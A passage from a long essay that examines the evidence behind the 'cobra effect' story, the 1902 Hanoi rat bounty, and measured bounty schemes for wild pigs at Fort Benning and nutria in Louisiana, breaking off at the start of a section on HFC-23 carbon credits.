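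The story's spread through economics teaching is harder to trace. The Friends of Snakes Society refers to "countless economics textbooks" but does not name one. Economists do know the story, and some doubt it. Bibek Debroy, who chaired the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, wrote in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* that he had seen nothing to suggest the events occurred. He also wrote that his colleagues use the story to argue that governments should be cautious and intervene only when they must. People who already believe this have little reason to check the story.

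### The versions compared

Popular writers have kept the outline of the story but varied the details. For example, the blog post *The Cobra effect* (A Learning Day, 2021) has the farms adding to the infestation even before anyone releases a snake. The table compares the modern versions with the two oldest claims.

| Version | Place | Proof of kill | Why officials stop or cut the payments | Ending |
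|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Advertiser, 1873 | Madras Presidency | Not stated | Expense | No release |
| Twain, 1907 | India | "Scalps" | Not stated | More snakes, but no release |
| Freakonomics, 2012 | Delhi | Skins | Too many skins arrive | Farmers release the cobras |
| Debroy in The Week | Delhi | Skins | They don't know what to do with the skins | Residents release the cobras |
| A Learning a Day, 2021 | Delhi | Skins | They see through the scam | Farmers release the cobras |
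| Wikipedia, October 2021 | Delhi | Dead cobras | They learn of the breeding | Breeders release the cobras |
| Le Breton, 2024 | Delhi | Dead cobras | They uncover the scheme | Breeders release the cobras onto the streets |

It is unclear which text first named Delhi or which first included the release. Both details are in the October 2012 podcast but are probably older. Mehrotra spoke as though he was repeating something familiar, and the reader on Hacker News already knew a version that ended with more cobras. Schwarz's 1996 manual is the earliest candidate for the first text with the release, if Brickman can be trusted. There is no good candidate for Delhi before 2001. None of the allegations from British India names the city, and Twain mentions only the country.

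Delhi may have entered the story because foreigners associate the city with Indian government, though no text confirms this. It became the capital of British India only in 1911, after nearly all the documented arguments about snake bounties, but a storyteller who needed a "person in charge" would naturally put him there.

The detail about skins may have an older origin. Curtis, the American newspaper correspondent, wrote in 1904 of a reward for every snake skin, although Nicholson's villagers brought him bags of whole cobras and the officials in Howrah wanted theirs alive. The tellers also disagree about how the fraud was discovered. Mehrotra and Debroy mention only officials with too many skins, not the discovery of a farm. The others say "the authorities", "the government" or "the British" found out. None of these versions names an official, a farmer or a year.

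Some retellings make up for this by adding background. *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, in the newsletter Consequences, describes snakes moving through Delhi's residential and commercial areas, and officials who see a reward as a way to use local labour without hiring a large workforce. These details are plausible for a colonial city, and they make the story sound researched.

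Most of the variations are harmless, but the release of the cobras, the least documented detail, changes what the story claims. Without it, the breeders only waste the government's money, and the story is not an example of a cobra effect in Siebert's sense.

### Whether to keep the name

The Friends of Snakes Society wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect". It argues that the story caricatured Indians as "cunning opportunists" and that repeating it uncritically perpetuates a colonial slur, now with an economist's authority behind it. It suggests "perverse incentive", "incentive trap", "policy backfire" or "unintended consequence" instead. In a related complaint, Le Breton writes that the popularity of a story with so little evidence reveals something about "the stories we choose to believe".

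The Driffield Times's sneer about "the wily Hindoo" supports the society's account of how the rumour sounded in 1876. Modern tellers are usually friendlier to the breeders. Wikipedia's editors called them "enterprising people", and the economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that he hoped he would have been quick to copy a neighbour who bred rats. The usual moral is that anyone would respond to such a bounty the same way, and Twain told such a story about his own children. Still, praising the people of Delhi for their enterprise accuses them of a fraud nobody has shown they committed. Some of the old condescension also survives. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market group, assures readers that the cobra effect doesn't only trouble "historical, seemingly 'primitive' communities".

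The society's substitutes are less precise than "cobra effect". Olivia Clemens created a perverse incentive, and her bill was an unintended consequence, but her bounty did get rid of the flies. "Policy backfire" comes closest to Siebert's meaning. The society's other suggestion is to redefine "cobra effect" as an example of how misinformation spreads, which would give a widely used term two unrelated meanings.

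Others repeat the story while admitting that it may be false. Debroy calls it "a wonderful story". *Incentives gone wrong*, on the blog Farnam Street, says the tale may be apocryphal but is so instructive that it is "worth a repeat", and A Learning a Day agrees. This is reasonable, because a parable can teach people to look for loopholes whether or not it happened.

Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* suggests how officials could have designed a better bounty, although its author looked for the original documents, found none and believes the events never happened. One proposal is to pay only for adult cobras, judged by length or weight, so that a breeder would have to feed a snake for years before earning anything. Another is to run the bounty for a month at a time and stop it without notice, before anyone has raised a brood. Paying only for adults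 would also have ended the one practice Phipson thought common in Bombay, hatching wild eggs to claim the bounty on the young, but it would have penalised people who came across a nest honestly.

Keeping the story is risky because its caveats get lost. Mehrotra told it without one, and the Freakonomics blurb has none either. Listeners who take the parable for history will also think they have learned something about how often bounties backfire, but an invented case is no evidence of that. The term "cobra effect" does little harm as a short name for a remedy that makes things worse, and writers can use it without telling the Delhi story as fact.

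The historian Michael Vann wants to rename the cobra effect. "I'm pushing for the rat effect," he told Freakonomics. He didn't explain why on the programme, but one obvious reason is that he had found the French administration's own records of killing rats in Hanoi. Unintended Consequences also mentions the proposal, but "cobra effect" remains the usual name.

A name based on a documented bounty would be an improvement, but it would not entirely meet the society's objection. The story would still be about colonial subjects outwitting Europeans, though with evidence that some of them did. Replacing Siebert's term with "rat effect" would also require evidence that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats, since proof of fraud is not enough.

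## The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902

There is much better evidence for the Hanoi bounty than for the Delhi one. Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, found a file of official daily figures for rats killed in the city in 1902, and later found reports that people had cheated to collect the reward. But Vann has given several inconsistent descriptions of the scheme, and nobody seems to have counted the living rats before or after it.

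### Sewers, rats and plague

France ruled Hanoi from 1883 and rebuilt much of it in a European style. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the Vietnamese and Chinese residents, about 90 per cent of the population, lived crammed into a third of the city. In the 1890s the French laid modern sewers. French villas got running water and flush toilets, while most people in the old quarter fetched water from public fountains, and collectors carried away their waste in buckets before dawn.

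Brown rats from southern China came to Hanoi on the new steamships and trains and settled in the sewers, where they had food and no predators. Vann writes in *Confessions of a Rogue Historian*, an essay about his work on the subject, that by 1902 people in the French neighbourhoods were reporting rats coming out of their toilets.

Plague frightened officials more than the toilets did. An epidemic from the Chinese province of Yunnan had reached Canton and Hong Kong in the 1890s and then spread by sea to India, Manila, Honolulu and San Francisco. The French researcher Alexandre Yersin had identified the plague bacillus in Hong Kong, and in 1898 another French researcher, Paul-Louis Simond, identified the role of rats and their fleas in spreading it. Killing rats was therefore current medical advice. Yersin himself came to Hanoi in 1902 to found a medical school.

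The city relied on a chain of proxy measures. Officials wanted less plague, but they could not count the cases they had prevented, so they counted dead rats, and later just tails. A tail might come from a living rat. Killing even thousands of rats might make little difference to the number in the sewers, and clearing the sewers would not stop plague from arriving by train.

Vann's accounts differ on whether plague had already reached Hanoi when the hunt began. In his essay, it had already killed people in both the Asian and the French neighbourhoods. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), he says officials wanted to kill the rats because they "feared the arrival of the plague". The difference matters for judging the bounty's results, because the bounty cannot have caused an outbreak that started before it.

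### A file of daily counts

Vann found the file in the spring of 1995 in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. He was a doctoral student researching the planning of Hanoi and had grown bored with tax and road-building documents. He asked for the file, labelled "Destruction of Animals in the City", because he liked the title. It held at least a hundred copies of the same form, each giving the number of rats killed on one day in the city's first and second districts.

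The daily counts began in about April 1902, with 500 rats on the first day and 700 on the second, and soon reached the thousands. Vann read some of the figures for Freakonomics, including 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, which he believed was the highest daily count. Days of 7,000 to 14,000 were not unusual. After the peak, the counts fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the last page, from July, records no rats.

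Some accounts give a slightly different peak from Vann's: 20,112 rats on 21 June. One of the two versions is probably a copying error, because the totals are so close and the digits of the day are reversed.

Vann warned Franceschini that colonial statistics need "a grain of salt" and that the daily count of dead rats was "really a best guess", even though the figures are exact and a clerk who paid by the rat had a reason to count carefully.

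The totals are also surprisingly high. Saha's *A Historiography of Great Animal Massacres* reports that Rangoon, the capital of British Burma and a larger city, recorded 345,750 rats killed in all of 1920–21. At 10,000 a day, Hanoi would have passed that total in five weeks. Hanoi's new sewers may have held a great many rats, but careless counting or rats brought in from outside the city could also explain the high figures.

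Vann says nothing in the file explained the numbers. He pieced the story together over the next two decades from other documents in archives in France and Vietnam.

### Hired hunters or the public?

Vann's accounts conflict most seriously over who killed the rats listed in the file. He told Freakonomics that the French paid Vietnamese exterminators to kill them in the sewers, and that the bounty came later because the exterminators were not reducing the number of rats. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which is based on an interview with Vann, gives the same order of events. In it, hired squads kill 20,114 rats on 12 June, and the administration then offers a cent a tail to anyone in the city.

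Vann's own essay does not mention the hired squads. He writes there that city employees quickly refused the work, that the administration offered the public a bounty, which ran from April into July, and that people handed in more than 20,000 tails in one day. In two other accounts, he attributes the highest daily figure in the file to work in the sewers.

The five accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Source of the large daily counts | Start of the public bounty | Payment per tail | How officials discovered the cheating |
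|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics, 2012 | Hired exterminators | After the hired hunt fell short | Not stated | A health official finds a rat farm |
| Gilbert, 2018 | Not stated | About three months before the discovery | About a penny | Rats without tails outside the city, then farms |
| Vann, 2019 | The public | April | Not stated | One rat without a tail, then farms |
| Saigoneer, 2019 | Hired squads | After 12 June | 1 cent | Rats without tails around the city |
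| Franceschini, 2020 | The public | April | "A few cents" | Farms, after three months |

Some of these differences may come from shortening a complicated story. Saigoneer writes that the French "extended" the bounty to anyone in the city, which suggests that the hired hunters were already earning a fixed sum for each rat. If so, the French began paying the hired men per rat in April and extended the offer to the public around mid-June, and Vann's later accounts combine the two stages.

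A document from 9 June supports this reading. In it, the Resident-Superior of Tonkin, the chief French official in northern Vietnam, reported complaints from French residents who kept meeting rat-catchers climbing out of manholes. IFLScience quotes an academic paper in which Vann describes such a worker as "covered in filth and carrying hundreds of bloody rat corpses". Men were therefore still bringing whole rats out of the sewers three days before the peak. A hundred men carrying 200 rats each could have produced the peak figure without help from the public. The abstract of Vann's 2003 article on the hunt also mentions teams of hired locals but no bounty.

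The sewer workers' strike is also hard to date. Vann told Franceschini that the workers refused to hunt rats and went on strike before the city offered a bounty. The comic-book part of Vann's later book shows trained sewer technicians complaining that they are not "coolies", a word for unskilled labourers. But a Dr. Serez apparently reported a strike for higher wages in July, about three months into the hunt.

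A July strike would explain why the counts fell to zero at least as well as the end of a bounty would. If officials had stopped paying for tails, people would presumably have stopped bringing them at once. Vann describes a decline over several days, which fits a strike that spread from one team to another, but would also fit stricter checking by clerks or a growing suspicion among sellers that payments were about to end.

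The order of events matters for judging the fraud. If the May and June figures count rats caught by hired hunters, most of those rats were probably dead, and the cheating with tails happened later and is mostly missing from the file. If they count tails handed in by the public, nobody knows how many of the rats died. If the bounty opened after 12 June and ended in July, people had at most seven weeks to cheat, compared with the figure of three months that Vann gave Gilbert and Franceschini.

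The rate of pay matters less. At one cent a tail (100 cents to the piastre), the city would have paid about 201 piastres on the peak day. The Vietnamese professor Nguyễn Văn Tuấn reportedly said that the rate had risen to four cents by 1904. That could explain the phrase "a few cents", but it would mean the French were still paying for rats two years after they supposedly gave up. The same report gives a total of 55 million rats killed, which would have taken more than seven years at 20,000 a day, so its other figures need confirmation.

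### Cutting off tails

According to Vann's essay, the French first paid for whole rats and soon had hundreds of carcasses at the city hall, possibly with infected fleas still on them. They then announced that they wanted only the tails. This was a sensible response to a real danger, but a tail was weaker proof of a kill, because a rat can live without one.

The simplest way to cheat was to catch a rat, cut off its tail and let it go. People usually say catchers did this so that the rat would breed and supply more tails. That made sense for a whole village that had agreed to do it, or for someone who controlled a good hunting ground. A catcher working alone had little to gain from sparing the rat, since he got his cent whether he killed it or not and somebody else might well catch its young. Some catchers may also have let rats go simply because they had no further use for them.

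Releasing a rat wasted the city's money but didn't add to the number of rats. Hanoi was left with about as many as if nobody had caught any.

The accounts disagree about how many tailless rats people saw, and where. In Vann's essay, an official reported seeing a single tailless rat in the suburbs in July. In the interview with Gilbert, there were "rats running around with no tails" just outside Hanoi, and in Saigoneer's article they were hobbling around the city itself. A single rat might have lost its tail in a trap or a fight, so the sighting became convincing only because investigators then found other kinds of cheating.

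### Farming rats

A rat farmer did not have to share the young rats with other catchers. Vann told Freakonomics that a health official inspecting a village on the edge of Hanoi, an area with smugglers and brothels, discovered people raising rats for their tails. In his essay and his interview with Gilbert, Vann mentions several farms, which officials found after tailless rats made them suspicious.

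Rats were far better suited to farming than cobras because they breed readily and grow fast. According to Saigoneer, one pair produces 35 to 70 young a year. At that rate, a pair would produce about 9 to 17 young in three months, worth 9 to 17 cents, and only about 5 to 9 in seven weeks.

These numbers make it unlikely that farms supplied most of the tails. To produce 100,000 tails in three months, farmers would have needed roughly 6,000 to 11,000 breeding pairs, and the file records hundreds of thousands of rats. Some of the young would have started breeding before the scheme ended, but too few to change this conclusion. A few farms could easily have existed and made their owners some money without affecting the totals much.

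Vann gave Franceschini a version in which local people farmed the rats, cut off their tails and then let them "go free to breed more rats". These two kinds of cheating make little sense together, because a farmer who released his rats would lose his breeding stock and would have to catch their young like everyone else.

### Bringing rats in from elsewhere

Vann also reports a smuggling network that brought rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Smugglers could have supplied far more tails than the farms because they could draw on the whole region and didn't have to wait for rats to breed. Nicholson had predicted the same fraud with cobras in Bangalore.

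The harm depended on what the smugglers carried. Vann told Gilbert that they trafficked in rats "to bring the tails to Hanoi". If people killed rats in the countryside and sent only the tails, the city was paying for pest control elsewhere, and only the French treasury was worse off. Live rats would have been much more dangerous, because some would have escaped, and any that carried infected fleas could have brought plague into the city that the bounty was meant to protect.

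According to Franceschini's interview, the network also dealt in "other rodents". A tail is harder to identify than a whole animal, and if clerks accepted the tails of these other rodents, Hanoi had much the same weakness as the Indian towns that paid for harmless snakes.

### Where the reports of cheating come from

The file does not explain its figures, so the evidence of cheating has to come from other documents. In these five accounts, Vann does not identify the official who saw the tailless rat, the village with the farm or the report that described either. He told Gilbert he had filled out the story from "a few other archival sources, some memoirs and medical records".

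Readers can check some of this material in a 2018 book of comics, essays and documents that Vann made with the artist Liz Clarke. The book reprints the police commissioner's "Destruction des animaux", presumably the file of daily counts. It also includes a memoir by Claude Bourrin covering 1898 to 1908, a report by Dr. Le Roy des Barres on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, and works on plague in Indochina by Dr. Ortholan and by Drs. Gaide and Bodet.

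Some of these kinds of document are better evidence than others. An inspector's July 1902 report on a farm he had visited would settle whether rat farming took place. A memoir or a later medical history might only repeat what people in Hanoi used to say, much as Beatson repeated hearsay when he told Fayrer's audience about snake breeding. Vann writes that "investigations" revealed the farms and the smuggling, so he evidently has official findings in mind.

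The evidence for rat farms is therefore better than the evidence for cobra farms, which no official is known to have reported seeing. However, it is still a historian's summary of what French officials reported. Vann does not say how many farms there were or how many rats they held, and mentions no arrest or trial, so the scale of the cheating is unclear.

### Did Hanoi end up with more rats?

Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious at having paid for a scheme that was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi", but he cites no count to support this. Saigoneer reports only that weeks passed with no noticeable difference in the number of rats.

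The increase is possible. Farmed rats could have escaped, smuggled ones could have got loose, and farmers could have opened the cages when the payments stopped. None of Vann's five accounts reports any of this. The release of the animals, which makes the Delhi story a true cobra effect, is undocumented in both cities. This is a problem for Vann's proposal to rename the cobra effect the "rat effect".

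Rat numbers might also have risen in 1902 without the bounty, because the sewers were new and ships and trains were still bringing more rats from China. Vann (2021) blames the sewers in the title of *Colonial Sewers Led to More Rats*.

Vann's evidence that the hired hunters failed is also indirect. He told Freakonomics that, from the daily figures, there seemed to be "an endless supply of rats" and the hunters were not "making a dent". But the figures count only the rats killed, and that number could have stayed high even if the rat population was falling, because more hunters joined in or they got better at it.

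Based on Saigoneer's breeding figures, Hanoi would have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 breeding pairs to replace 10,000 dead rats a day, even if all their young survived. The city may have had that many. If it didn't, either the hunt reduced the number of rats for a time, or some of the rats recorded in the file as killed came from somewhere else or were never killed.

The link between the bounty and later plague deaths is even weaker. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* reports an outbreak by 1906 that killed at least 263 people, most of them Vietnamese, and blames it on infected rats. Culture Trip mentions the same deaths right after describing how the French abolished the bounty. Neither says the bounty caused the outbreak, but a reader could easily conclude that it did.

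Few wild rats live for more than a year or two, so four years is a long time for a rat population. Plague could also have arrived again at any time by rail or sea. An earlier outbreak, in 1903, reportedly killed 110 people in the city and would be a more plausible result of the bounty. But Hanoi was holding an international exhibition that winter, and the goods arriving from around the world could also have brought plague. Nobody has compared Hanoi with a similar port that paid no bounty, so it is impossible to tell from the deaths whether the bounty made the plague worse, reduced it or had no effect.

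After giving up on the bounty, the French isolated the sick, burned the homes of victims and took away bodies for cremation, which prevented families from honouring their dead in the usual way. Vann told Saigoneer that in one case they surrounded a house with a pit of lye and set the house on fire, and burning rats came running out. He thinks these harsher measures did more against plague than the bounty had, but they led to demonstrations across the city. They can't be blamed on the bounty's failure, because the authorities might have taken them anyway. Officials in Honolulu had already burned down that city's Chinatown while fighting plague.

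### Relying on one historian

Most of what English-language writers say about the Hanoi bounty comes from Vann. The bounty was a small part of his 1999 dissertation and then the subject of his 2003 article, which he expected a few dozen colleagues to read. Economists and business journalists took up the story after he appeared on Freakonomics in 2012. Later versions agree on the outline because they share a source, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

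Academic reviewers liked the 2018 book. One praised it for showing Vann as a lecturer in the comic, which reminds readers that this is a historian's interpretation. The reviewer also pointed out that British Malaya had rat bounties too, and that teachers there were still encouraging pupils to kill rats in 1926. Neither this reviewer nor a second, writing in French, examined the evidence for the rat farms. In a survey of historical writing about mass killings of animals, Saha mentions Vann's article and describes the killing in Hanoi as "largely bureaucratised and routinised", but does not discuss the fraud.

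Saha also calls the book a graphic novel, a description that Vann regularly corrects because novels are fiction. Vann does admit that he invented two Frenchmen who stroll through the city discussing events, because his editor wanted characters. For historical figures such as Governor-General Paul Doumer, he drew on memoirs and archives. The comic is therefore a poor source for what anyone said about the rats, and the documents printed after it are better evidence.

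The French-language review made the more serious criticism that, because Vann worked mainly from French sources, Vietnamese people appear in the book only in scraps of whispered conversation and a few translated poems, and that his argument about their resistance to the colonial state gets little space. Vann calls the cheating "an incredible story of the Vietnamese resisting colonialism". But he quotes no rat-catcher, farmer or smuggler in any of the five accounts, and a bounty of one cent a tail would have attracted people with no political motive.

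## Three later schemes whose results were measured

Nobody counted the live cobras in India or the live rats in Hanoi, so the effect of those bounties on the pests is largely guesswork. Three later schemes were better measured. Researchers surveyed the wild pigs on an American army base while the base was paying for their tails. Officials in Louisiana have measured the damage done by a marsh rodent every year since 1998, and began paying for its tails in 2002. Chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas had to report how much of it they made.

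### Wild pigs at Fort Benning

Fort Benning is an infantry training base of 737 square kilometres on the border of Georgia and Alabama. Its wild pigs eat protected animals such as gopher tortoises, dig up rare plants and disrupt military training. In June 2007 the base began paying hunters for pigs' tails, hoping to eradicate the pigs. The Freakonomics episode on the cobra effect gives the bounty as $40. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) reports that it began at $25 and rose to $40 in January 2008, after hunters complained about the cost of fuel.

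The three researchers, from Auburn University in Alabama, were already surveying the pigs for another project. They worked in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each, 8 kilometres apart, which the base's conservation staff had selected for an earlier pig study. In the southern area hunters could use traps, put out bait and, with a permit, shoot at night. In the northern area they could hunt only by day and without bait. The bounty applied in both areas, so the study had no comparison area without one.

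The researchers set up cameras at 24 to 27 sites in each area, put down a little corn and took a picture every three minutes for five or seven days at a time. They did this five times in the south and eight times in the north between July 2007 and February 2008, and collected about 875,000 pictures. About 40 per cent of the pigs had plain coats and were too alike to count individually. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates, from repeated counts at each site, how many pigs use the site and how likely the camera is to photograph them. They then divided the estimated number of pigs by the area the cameras covered to get a density.

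| Measure | South, first survey | South, last survey | North, first survey | North, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.19–1.93 | 3.01–4.12 | 1.15–2.18 | 1.49–2.54 |
| Average size of a family group | 4.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Young per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Pig density in the south more than doubled. The rise in the north could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap. The southern figures imply about 76 pigs at the start and 166 at the end, even though hunters reported killing 78 in between. Some of the additional pigs may have come from elsewhere to eat the bait.

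Across the whole base, hunters handed in 1,138 tails in about nine months. They had already been killing an average of 939 pigs a year without a bounty. The bounty therefore added roughly 200 to 430 kills, depending on how much of a normal year's hunting falls in those nine months. The base spent $57,296 on bounties, traps and bait, or roughly $130 to $290 for each additional pig.

### Why the pigs multiplied

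Ditchkoff and colleagues propose two main hypotheses. The first is that bait helped the pigs reproduce, since well-fed sows have more young. The base gave hunters 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste to put out. Robert Holtfreter, one of the three researchers, told Freakonomics that the waste included steaks and dinner rolls. Hunters would shoot three or four pigs out of a group of 15 or 20, and the rest went on eating and learned to recognise the sound of tyres on gravel.

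The second is the hunters' choice of animals. Males made up 45 per cent of the pigs killed in the southern area, and the researchers think some hunters were after trophies. One boar can mate with many sows, so killing boars hardly affects the number of piglets.

Bait could explain the difference between the two areas, but so could natural food. A drought was ending, and the autumn of 2007 brought an unusually large crop of acorns. The southern area was mostly low-lying hardwood forest, where oaks are common, while the northern area was mostly pine, so the south probably had more natural food as well as more bait. The number of young per sow also rose almost as much in the north, where hunters put out no bait, although the cameras recorded so few family groups there that this figure is very uncertain. Some of the growth was probably also recovery, since earlier surveys had put the southern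 density at 2.74 in 2006, before it fell to about 1.5 in the summer of 2007. Ditchkoff and colleagues mention the drought, the acorns and the low starting point, and conclude that these combined with the bait to create ideal conditions for pigs.

The evidence about trophy hunting is weaker. Hunters in the southern area killed 35 males and 43 females, which doesn't show much preference for males, especially as the first survey there had recorded about two adult males for every adult female. By the last survey females outnumbered males, so the hunting may have removed a large share of the boars. But shooting boars can only explain why the bounty failed to reduce the population, while the bait could have made it grow.

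### The bought tails

The popular explanation is fraud. According to the blurb for the Freakonomics programme on Delhi, Hanoi and Fort Benning, bounty seekers in each place found "creative ways to maximize their payoff". At Fort Benning, they supposedly bought tails from butchers and pig farmers.

There is some evidence that people tried. Jason Daffin, who ran a meat-processing business near the base, told Freakonomics that callers had asked him to save tails for them and that he had refused. A local taxidermist passed on a similar story from a friend with a pig farm, and pointed out that a piglet cost only $5 or $10. Holtfreter was suspicious of the forms that hunters filled in with each batch of tails. On one form, a hunter claimed 30 pigs in two weeks at a place Holtfreter knew as a sandy hill where tanks trained. But when the programme's reporter asked two of the base's wildlife staff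 whether anyone had handed in bought tails, one declined to comment and the other, Mark Thornton, said he had no record of it.

Ditchkoff and colleagues also report that the base paid $35,950 for the 1,138 tails, a small clue that Freakonomics didn't mention. That total works out exactly if the base bought 638 tails at $25 and 500 at $40, which would mean that tails arrived nearly three times as fast after the price went up. Hunters may have worked harder for the extra money, or some may have started buying tails.

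*Feral Swine Damage Management* (2015), by the US government's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, repeats "reports" of tails from meat-processing plants as an argument against bounties. Its source is an unpublished 2009 report by Holtfreter and others, so it is not independent evidence for what he told Freakonomics. In their published study (2017), he and his colleagues wrote that bounties often lead to fraud but did not say that this one had.

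The requests for tails are therefore fairly well attested, but the sales remain a rumour. Even many sales would not explain the growth, because a tail from a slaughterhouse costs the army $40 without changing the number of wild pigs. Sales would only help to explain why the many kills hunters reported had so little effect. The bounty ended after three years and about $125,000 in payments, but the camera surveys cover only the first nine months.

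### Nutria in Louisiana

The nutria is a large South American rodent that lives in marshes and eats the plants holding the soil together. Louisiana's nutria descend from animals that escaped or were released from fur farms in the 1930s. For about twenty years from 1962, the fur trade kept their numbers down. The official annual report, *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025* (Manuel, 2025), puts the peak harvest at 1.8 million pelts in 1976, worth $15.7 million to trappers. Prices then collapsed, trappers stopped, and landowners began to complain about bare marsh.

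The state legislature created a bounty of 25 cents a nutria in 1958 but never funded it. The current programme began paying $4 a tail in the 2002–03 season and raised this to $5 in 2006 and $6 in 2019. Its goal is to remove 400,000 nutria a year.

The tails show only how many nutria people claim to have killed, so the state measures damage to the marsh separately. Each spring two observers fly over the coast in a helicopter along 155 lines about 1.8 miles apart, land wherever they see damage, and map its edges. They can see only about a quarter of a mile on each side, so they multiply the damaged area they map by 3.75 to estimate the damage along the whole coast.

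| Year of survey | Nutria taken in the preceding season | Estimated damage (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 114,646 | 102,585 |
| 2002, before the bounty | 24,683 | 79,444 |
| 2003 | 308,160 | 82,080 |
| 2006 | 168,843 | 55,755 |
| 2010 | 445,963 | 8,475 |
| 2014 | 388,264 | 4,181 |
| 2017 | 216,052 | 5,866 |
| 2018 | 170,471 | 16,424 |
| 2021 | 312,118 | 8,436 |
| 2022 | 203,824 | 4,682 |
| 2025 | 357,015 | 3,854 |

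The number of nutria taken rose more than twelvefold in the first season, and estimated damage has fallen by 95 per cent since 2003. The Coastwide Nutria Control Program claims a fall of more than 90 per cent. In an April 2026 presentation, the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries (2026) still gave the spring 2025 figure as its latest.

### Did the nutria bounty cause the improvement?

The best evidence that it did comes from the years when hunters lost interest. They handed in 349,235 tails in the 2015–16 season, 216,052 the next season and 170,471 the season after that. Damage nearly tripled between the 2017 and 2018 surveys. After the state raised the payment to $6, hunters handed in more tails and the damage went down again. The fur trade provides similar evidence, since there were no reports of nutria damaging wetlands while trappers were selling a million pelts a year.

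The match is far from perfect, however. Damage had already fallen by more than a fifth between 1999 and 2002, when hardly anyone was trapping. It also fell sharply in 2022 after a season with only 203,824 tails. Manuel lists other influences on the number of nutria taken, including droughts, hurricanes and poor crabbing in early 2024, which led many commercial crabbers to take up nutria hunting. Droughts and hurricanes may well affect the marsh too.

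The survey leaves out salt marsh, where nutria are few, and swamps and farmland, where observers can't reliably identify the damage from the air. About a third of the nutria taken in 2024–25 came from these places. Manuel expects more of the animals to move into swamps as the open marsh breaks up, and the survey would miss any damage there.

The total for damaged marsh also excludes marsh that has turned into open water. In 2025 the observers mapped 1,028 damaged acres along their flight lines, 451 fewer than in 2024, but they recorded another 128 acres at the same sites as converted to open water. No site had recovered, so some of that year's apparent improvement may be due to this loss of marsh.

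Paying by the tail doesn't send hunters where they are needed most, either. Terrebonne Parish had 93 per cent of the damaged acres in 2025 but supplied only about 10 per cent of the tails. Plaquemines Parish supplied 29 per cent and had no recorded damage. Hunters may prefer places that are easy to reach, but Plaquemines may also have no damage because they hunt there so much.

Despite these problems, the programme has met its own goal of significantly reducing the damage. The damaged area fell from about 80,000 acres to 4,000, which is too large a drop for the survey's known weaknesses to explain easily, and the improvement has lasted for fifteen years apart from a rebound around 2018. Hunters have reached the target of 400,000 nutria in only two of 23 seasons. The marsh improved even though the target was usually missed, which is the reverse of the usual story about perverse incentives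 and gives people less reason to retell it.

The payments have not solved the problem, and the state has to keep making them for work that the fur trade once did at no public expense. Manuel's table gives total payments of $42.5 million, but this is the number of tails since 2002 multiplied by today's payment of $6. The yearly payments in the same table add up to about $36 million.

### Rules against cheating

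A nutria, like a rat, can live without its tail, so a tail doesn't prove that the animal was killed. Under the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program*, hunters must register, hold a trapping licence and have the landowner's signed permission. They must bring in whole tails more than seven inches long, fresh or well preserved, and separate enough to count. They must also declare where they took the animals, and nutria from outside their registered land don't qualify. The minimum length presumably rules out young animals, much like the suggestion that Delhi should have paid only for adult cobras.

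The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Coastwide Nutria Control Program Application Form* for 2025–26 adds that nobody may possess detached tails outside the season, which makes it harder to stockpile them year-round. Department employees cannot take part. At the collection point, a contractor counts the tails in front of the hunter and marks the hunting area on a digital map. State staff check some counts at random. The contractor then dumps the tails in a waste pit under supervision, so that nobody can claim for the same tail twice.

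These checks give the state a reliable count of the tails it has bought, but they can't show that the nutria is dead. In February 2023 state agents arrested a man who held a programme card, after a tip about a video he had posted. Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Agents Arrest Man for Wildlife Violations in St. Mary Parish* (2023) describes the video as showing him hooking a nutria, cutting off its tail and letting the injured animal go. Agents found several more videos, including some in which he taught a child to do it.

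People had reported the same trick in Hanoi, but here investigators had it on film. The charges were for cruelty, illegal hunting and involving a minor, but not fraud. The local radio station KPEL 96.5, citing a newspaper report, said it was unclear why he had spared the animals. Although the arrest does not show how common the practice is, it shows the limits of the official checks, since the agents learned of it from social media and not from anything at a collection point.

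Farming nutria for their tails would be a more serious threat to the programme, but nothing in the official report suggests that anyone does it. Louisiana's original fur farms failed because of low pelt prices and poor breeding, so a tail farmer paid $6 an animal might not do much better. One participant handed in 63,118 tails in 2024–25, worth about $379,000, an average of nearly 480 tails a day over the season. Participants may employ registered assistants, and the state has not suggested that anything was wrong. But someone who earns that much from nutria has little reason to want them gone. APHIS likewise warns that a bounty on pigs can encourage people to maintain the population for a steady income.

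### What a tonne of HFC-23 was worth

HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, industrialised countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits for projects in developing countries. Joint Implementation did the same for projects in other industrialised countries and in former communist countries such as Russia.

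A plant that destroyed its HFC-23 earned credits in proportion to the warming it prevented. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* describes the gas as 12,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide. If destroying a tonne earned a slightly lower 11,700 credits, and a plant made three tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, it would earn 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits for each tonne of refrigerant it produced.

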